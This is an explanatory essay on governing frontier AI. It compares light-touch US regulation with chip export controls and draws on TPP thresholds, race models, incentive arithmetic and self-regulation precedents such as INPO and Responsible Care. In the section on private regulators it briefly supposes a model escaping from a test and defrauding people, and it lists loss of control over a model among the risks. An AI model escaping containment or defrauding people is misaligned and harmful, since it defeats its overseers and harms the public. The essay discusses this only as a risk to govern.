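# Light-touch regulation and export controls as ways to manage the risks of frontier AI

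## What light-touch regulation and export controls are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a chemistry paper, and people can use the same skills to cause harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the dangers that recur across US state bills: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control over the model.

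The United States has relied mainly on two tools against these dangers. Light-touch regulation lets American developers release what they build, and in return they make promises, accept some testing and publish some documents. Export controls keep advanced chips away from rivals, especially China.

Both tools depend on how companies make these models. Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through it while computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The computing power needed to train and run a model is called compute. People measure it in arithmetic operations or, more roughly, by number of chips. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations.

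Compute appeals to regulators because it is easier to monitor and control than data or ideas. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Finally, the operations used to train a model can be counted, and the total is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be.

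Weights are much harder to control. Most leading American companies keep theirs on their own servers and sell access, so they can filter requests and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards.

### From pledge to licence

Governments can oversee their own developers in ways that run from almost nothing to something like the approval of a new drug. From weakest to strongest:

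1. A company's own pledge. This usually takes the form of a safety framework, a document in which the company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company wrote it and can rewrite it.
2. A pledge made to governments. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. A company that breaks such a pledge risks embarrassment, and no fine.
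3. Voluntary testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute also works by agreement, and a White House order of June 2026 kept the American arrangement voluntary.
4. A disclosure law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige large developers to publish a safety framework. Hiring an outside auditor remains optional, though the developer must disclose whether it did.
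5. A compulsory audit. Illinois's SB 315 turns outside evaluation into a duty.
6. A licence to release. The developer must wait for a government's permission before the model goes out. OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, but CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals since then have gone nowhere.

Light-touch regulation is oversight that stops short of licensing, which is the most important dividing line because it gives an official the power to refuse a release. Light-touch regulation relies instead on pledges, voluntary testing, disclosure, or audits of the company's choosing. The company still decides when to release, and how much the government learns about that decision depends on the arrangement. Light-touch rules can be mandatory, as with a law that requires disclosure.

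CSIS describes the Illinois law, which requires companies to undergo an outside audit, as light-touch, along with the California and New York laws. That seems defensible, since the auditor can issue a bad report but has no veto. But because the audit is compulsory, the Illinois law is a borderline case and could also reasonably be classified as not light-touch.

### What export controls cover

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, maintains the American list that covers AI chips. Officials refuse licence applications under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve them, but may well approve those under "case-by-case review".

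Export controls on AI center on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also controls the machines that make chips, since a country that cannot buy advanced processors will try to make its own. In December 2024, the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

American export controls have also targeted model weights and remote access to chips. From January 2025 the rules included a control on the weights of advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it and has since removed it. (In June 2026 the government also used an export directive to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.) Remote access, which was added later, means renting the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre, often in a third country. For years the bureau advised that such a rental was not an export,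 because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from that advice.

The official aims of chip controls are narrower than reducing "AI risk". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies them by China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons and missiles, and its surveillance of its own citizens. Anyone who defends chip controls as protection against accidents, criminal misuse or loss of control has to make that case separately.

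### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022. The bureau required licences for the most advanced AI chips going to China, with a presumption of denial, and for a range of chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023. The bureau rewrote the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia, the dominant American designer, had built to fall just below the old ones. It also extended the rules to more countries and to the overseas branches of Chinese companies.
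- January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement, sorted countries into tiers and added the control on model weights.
- May 2025. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, days before companies had to comply. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the decision followed complaints from chipmakers and from countries in the lower tiers. No replacement arrived for eighteen months, and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* connects that gap to the growth of data centres in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy.
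- December 2025. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January, moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among the conditions, Chinese shipments of a product may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first.
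- November 2026. A new rule put remote access by Chinese-headquartered companies under licence above a set amount of computing power, added licence requirements for five more countries and, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out, formally repealed the diffusion rule along with its control on weights.

### How the rules measure a chip

Most of this history turns on one number, total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the definition:

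$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of these steps, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value the formula gives.

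Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, the chip performs twice as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion, which would double the TPP. That is the speed when the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the bureau counts only the "dense" speed, without skipping. The dense figure is consistent with the November 2026 rule's remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts at about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by the dense TPP of 15,824 gives 758.

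The 2022 rule used the same arithmetic under another name, with a threshold of 4,800, equal to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It controlled only chips that met this threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some sense, because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly swap results, and slow links delay the work. But Nvidia could also see from it exactly what to change. The H800 was close to an H100 with slower connections. Its speed was more than three times the threshold, but it exchanged data at less than 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could legally sell it to China. Quartz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained models on it.

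In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect condition because it had concluded that chips outside the old rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. From then on, a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to bring a chip, including the H800, under the controls.

The bureau also foresaw the next dodge, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips. So it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip below 4,800 still came under control if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. (For the weaker of these chips the seller could notify the bureau and wait 25 days, instead of applying for a licence.)

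Nvidia responded with the H20, which it evidently designed to fall just short of these limits. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the chip at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU* puts its density at 2.90, below the 3.2 at which the controls would have covered a chip of that speed.

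| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Under the 2022 thresholds | Under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | over 600 | controlled | controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | under 600 | not controlled | controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not controlled | not controlled |

TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, which also affects how fast a chip runs a model. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on running large models efficiently, reports that the H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, which agrees with the TPP figures, but equal or higher memory bandwidth. When a model writes an answer piece by piece, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20's slow arithmetic makes little difference. When the model reads a long prompt, arithmetic is the bottleneck and the H20 performs poorly. A limit on arithmetic speed therefore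 greatly restricts some uses of a chip and barely affects others. The January 2026 rule also caps memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes per second, alongside its TPP ceiling of 21,000.

Those ceilings are generous. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, or 3.3 times the 2023 threshold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at almost ten times the threshold, which is consistent with using the 1,600 threshold instead. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated that the policy change could shrink the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. This 6.7-fold reduction matches the performance increase from an H20 to an H200. The H200 still requires a licence, so the smaller gap depends on China getting chips it can't freely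 buy.

### Three questions for both tools

Light-touch regulation applies to a country's own developers, while export controls are meant to restrict rivals, although the legal duty falls on sellers such as Nvidia. This makes the two odd to compare, and people who argue for one as a substitute for the other are often talking about different dangers. Both can still be judged by whether they address the risk, whether anyone can check compliance, and what happens when they fail.

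Neither approach covers every frontier model. A promise from a company in San Francisco has no effect on an open-weight model from Hangzhou, and a limit on chip sales to China does not stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home.

Compliance is hard to check under both light-touch regulation and export controls. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical means of verifying them. Chips are physical objects, so they can in principle be counted, but export controls also depend on officials being able to tell who is using a chip after the sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves don't give officials any of these abilities.

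The tools also fail in different ways. If a company breaks a safety pledge, the first sign may be a model already in public use, and a model released with open weights cannot be recalled. Chip controls tend to fail gradually, because a smuggled server adds only a little to a rival's computing power and the controls still limit the rest of its supply.

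## Why commercial incentives may undermine or support voluntary safety

Light-touch regulation leaves the release decision with the company, so safety depends heavily on whether a profit-seeking company would choose to be careful. Suppose a developer has finished a new model and could spend another month testing it. The month would cost the developer $500 million in lost sales and a weaker competitive position, and would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%.

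Delaying the release by a month is worthwhile for society. It lowers the chance of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point, which avoids $1 billion of expected harm, twice the $500 million the delay costs the developer. (It would no longer be worthwhile if customers lost more than another $500 million by waiting.) But the company can lose at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, so the delay reduces its own expected losses by only $100 million. Waiting would leave it $400 million worse off, so it releases the model without the delay.

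Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The company in this example knows the odds exactly and still releases.

A penalty for releasing early would change the company's decision if its expected cost exceeded $400 million. If inspectors caught one early release in ten, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. Making the company pay only after an accident works much less well. The delay reduces the risk of an accident by only one percentage point, so waiting would make financial sense only if an accident would cost the company more than $50 billion, and it has only $10 billion to lose.

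### The race model

Some of that $500 million would go to rivals that did not wait. If every developer waited the same month, each would lose less, but none can be sure the others will wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

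Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now ε more likely to fail. Gain and loss balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams lower s because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its AI riskier.

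The results depend on what the teams know. The table gives the formulas' results for fully hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 2, which means the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

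A team that knows it is weak takes risks with safety, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level above 0.3, the second team could overtake it by abandoning precautions altogether. A close race is therefore very dangerous when everyone knows it is close.

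Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats a large field. Enmity has a large effect throughout. Halving it in the two-team case lowers the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%.

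The model depends on strong assumptions. There is one prize, only the winner's precautions matter, and cutting safety always makes a team faster. Each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, and no customer pays extra for a safer product. Real developers sell competing AI models at the same time, and a careless developer in third place can still cause an accident. So the model shows how rivalry could make a careful team careless, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

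### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, rather than choosing once. Safety research advances at a steady pace, the risk of disaster grows as the leading model gets further ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can hold back to the pace of safety research without any regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Both firms would earn more by holding back together, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race as well.

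In this version, knowing about a rival helps sustain restraint. If firms develop in secret and reveal only what they deploy, one can build a lead before the other reacts, and at intermediate risk restraint survives only if that delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it. The teams in the 2013 model move only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Frontier developers release systems repeatedly and react to one another, so the newer model is a better guide to disclosure rules.

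But these firms hold back because a disaster would ruin them. They have much less reason to hold back when an accident would mostly hurt other people and the developer would stay in business.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much faster AI labs move when racing than would be best even for themselves. Gan considers three labs progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If they all moved at the pace best for the labs, without counting the public's losses, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

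In Gan's model, if one lab alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a rule binding all three labs would achieve, so a lone pledge helps somewhat. Promises to devote more computing power to safety also help. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the risk falls to about 54%, even though the labs respond by racing harder. These results depend heavily on how dangerous the technology is to begin with. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

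Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. In their model, adding more firms also makes things worse, because competition moves a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed.

There is less evidence from actual people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. Each round, players chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that went 50% further and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would matter. The results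 supported neither prediction. A later look at the data showed that players were more likely to choose the unsafe step just after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind led to unsafe choices is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals copy each other's unsafe choices, but it did not test whether this happens in companies with billions at stake.

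### What regulators know and what rules cost

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that this gap tends to make regulators defer to the firms they regulate, often without corruption. Lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies also stand to lose business to AI, and a single powerful agency would give them one place to press for rules that slow AI down. Agencies also adopt new technology late and often lack money. Ball cites the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has had to enforce the chip controls with outdated computer systems.

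These are good reasons to doubt an agency's judgement, but they give little reason to think companies will choose well. The developer in the opening example had perfect information and still had the wrong incentives. The knowledge gap also supports disclosure, since officials who couldn't design a good safety test can still demand the results of the company's own tests.

Rules written early can lock in the wrong practice. Many proposals defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Ball points out that many of these thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which appeared afterward and get much of their ability from a later stage of training. A fixed threshold also covers smaller and smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. That would solve much of the problem, which suggests that the problem came from how legislators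 defined what to regulate.

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, makes a more gradual version of the argument, in which companies first try a practice voluntarily and lawmakers then require it if it works, as happened in aviation. The strongest objection, which Wildeford also raises, is that aviation had decades to learn from its failures, while AI is moving much faster and there might be no second attempt after a bad enough accident.

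A safety rule might protect the biggest developers from competition, because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites several figures on the burden of regulation. The average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and one study found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store.

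However, those privacy laws apply across the economy, while a frontier AI rule might cover only a handful of companies. When the threshold of 10^26 training operations was first proposed in 2023, reaching it cost roughly $100 million. A company that can spend that much on one model can afford a compliance department. As prices fall, legislators can add a minimum training cost in dollars, as California's did in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

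### What rewards care without a regulator

A company may be careful because its customers insist. Ball expects frontier developers to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries such as banking. This pressure should work well for failures that buyers notice and suffer themselves, such as leaked data or bad advice, but it works badly for rare accidents, because customers could hardly tell a safer developer from a riskier one by their records. A developer that takes the 2% risk on each of ten releases has an 82% chance of avoiding an accident, compared with 90% for one that takes the 1% risk. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of other people.

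Before anything goes wrong, insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, but they need some idea of how likely a claim is and how large it could get. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, struggling to get affordable cover. An insurer that can't estimate its risk may raise everyone's premium or leave the market, and then careful companies get no reward. Insurance is also limited by what a company can lose, since one that can lose at most $10 billion has little reason to buy $100 billion of cover.

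Voluntary pledges can affect liability, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A precaution that most developers adopt can therefore become the standard for the rest, which Wildeford counts among the main advantages of voluntary commitments. But if the whole industry skips a test, a victim may find it harder to argue that one company should have run it. Liability also works poorly for very large harms, because the company responsible may go bankrupt before paying full compensation, and for harms that are hard to trace. If someone planned a cyberattack with the help of three chatbots, for example, the victim would have to prove whose safeguards mattered.

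The threat of law has neither of these weaknesses. Legislators can act after a near miss, and they don't have to prove which company caused a particular harm. Suppose a law would cost the developer $8 billion, and releasing early makes that law five percentage points more likely. That adds the missing $400 million to the expected cost of releasing early. But the law would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so each is somewhat tempted to let the others protect the industry's reputation. Wildeford adds that the threat only works while governments and the public are paying attention, which is hard to sustain through years without an accident.

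The threat of legislation is the most promising of these pressures for rare and very large harms, although insurers can help up to the limit of their cover. For untraceable harm, legislation is nearly the only pressure left. Both legislators and insurers need to know what happens inside the company, but a purely voluntary system lets the company decide what to tell them.

### Private regulators

Ball proposes to keep the flexibility of voluntary schemes while giving companies a stronger reason to join. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose a body or stay out. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that its customers caused by misusing a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for its own accidents,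 such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people.

Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI with the telephone network, since fraud victims can't sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a phone company, can help plan the fraud, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests.

Competition between private regulators might also favour the most lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose protection at once. Companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator with careless clients. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. The commission might be very reluctant to use it if most of the industry had chosen the same regulator.

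The bigger difficulty is that protection from lawsuits isn't worth much to a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway. Suppose the $100 billion accident would come from a customer's misuse, and the private regulator requires the extra month of testing. Joining would cost the developer $500 million, while staying out and releasing immediately would carry an expected loss of 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. The developer would therefore stay out unless certification brought in more than $300 million of extra business. Ball thinks the certificate's effect on reputation could matter more than an ordinary fine, which may be right for developers that sell to cautious corporate customers. To get developers to take expensive precautions against rare disasters, the scheme would probably have to penalize staying out.

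### Making compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation, think AI will reduce the cost of obeying the rules. Future systems could attack a new model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests, monitor incidents, write the required reports and answer a regulator's questions. These systems could not guard a data centre or replace tests that need human judgement.

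One proposal is for a legislature to pass a safety rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. In one illustration, the rule would start after the Commerce Secretary determined that a tool could identify covered models with error rates of at most 1%, at a price of at most $10,000 per model. Small firms would know their costs in advance, and software companies would have a reason to build the tool.

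O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that harmful capabilities may arrive before the tool does, in which case the rule would not be in effect when people need it. The trigger is therefore sensible for paperwork but poorly suited to safeguards against catastrophe. The error limit also matters, because the models a tool wrongly clears could include the most dangerous ones.

Automation might shorten testing, though not a waiting period that the law fixes in months. In the opening example, if the cost of delay rises evenly over the month, tools that did the same testing in under six days would bring that cost below $100 million, and the developer would wait voluntarily.

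## What self-regulation did in other industries

If the incentive arguments are right, companies will readily join a safety scheme but skimp on the expensive parts unless somebody checks. The best evidence comes from the American chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980, and most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched an American version of Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to adopt it.

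The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution by a set amount. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

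In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care became cleaner. They used a federal database to which plants must report their toxic emissions, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

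Firms that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but this test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

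The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among firms outside the Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at non-members, in which case comparing the two groups understates what it achieved. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The study did not measure accidents, which are the closest parallel to the dangers of frontier AI.

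King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A dirty firm gains a lot from membership because it looks like the clean members and can tell a court that it followed normal practice. The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico viewed Responsible Care more favorably. It cited evidence that executives of leading firms pressed laggards to adopt the codes. Both accounts could be true, since a company can adopt a code without polluting less.

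The industry eventually changed the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power has a better record with self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to it since.

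The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20. Some are permanent staff, and the rest are on loan from the industry, including some who come from other utilities for that one inspection. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room once a year and tells them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 10% to 15% of sites get a 3 or a 4, or seven to ten of the 66 operating at the time. The chief executive responsible for a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s.

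Poor grades from INPO cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them, because the utilities' mutual insurer sees the grades and charges well-run sites less. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance.

INPO is also backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, noted that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. The NRC does, and if a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC hears of it. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was unhappy with the company's response and kept pressing. The NRC eventually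 ordered a shutdown, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting, and by 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs.

In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and not all of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every utility joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the evidence that INPO worked is less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. There were also failures under INPO, such as the badly degraded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002.

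Still, it's easy to see why INPO would work better. The arrangement is best known by the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add that there were few utilities and that government regulation limited competition between them. Safety also paid for itself. A chemical company could repair its reputation with advertising, but a utility had to get its reactor running again. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

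This arrangement is now under strain. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which its chair justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends on having a regulator in the background, cutting inspections to save money risks weakening it.

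### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Unlike light-touch regulation, aviation regulation requires a licence, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. But the FAA has long relied on engineers employed by manufacturers to approve some of the technical work on its behalf. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised this as a good way to share experts. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

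The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both planes, a fault in a single sensor could cause a new flight-control system, MCAS, to push the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

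The committee found several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did not pass on safety information. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not change the design adequately, and the employee did not tell the FAA.

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules. That is hardly reassuring, and it complicates the case for licensing AI models. An official with the power to refuse a release may still approve a dangerous one if all the official's information comes from people the developer pays.

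### From voluntary practice to requirement

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) offers the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a more recent precedent than aviation for Wildeford's path from voluntary practice to law. NIST published the framework in 2014 as a voluntary guide for private companies on managing security risks. In 2016 officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around its categories. A 2017 presidential order then required agencies to use the framework and to report within 90 days how they were doing so. An agency that did badly could lose part of its technology budget.

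The framework spread to companies through government contracts. Ohio, Utah and several other states also gave companies a legal defence against data-breach lawsuits if they follow recognised security standards, including this one. But the framework generally remains voluntary for private infrastructure. Liu's evidence shows how many organisations adopted it, but not how many attacks it prevented.

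The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights achieved little by comparison. It began in 2012 as a set of voluntary principles, and the administration drafted a law in 2015 that found no sponsor in Congress. Liu argues that this happened because the president can give orders to federal agencies but not to Facebook. The government buys a lot of AI, though, so it could require safety tests in its contracts. This would be useful, but a developer could still decline the contract and release the model to everyone else.

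### FINRA and the Hassabis proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets daily for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business.

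Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* borrows the industry funding and the federal oversight. The money would pay for computing power and, as INPO's dues do, for experts whom a government agency might struggle to hire. The board would include independent experts. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model, foreign or domestic, with open or closed weights, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

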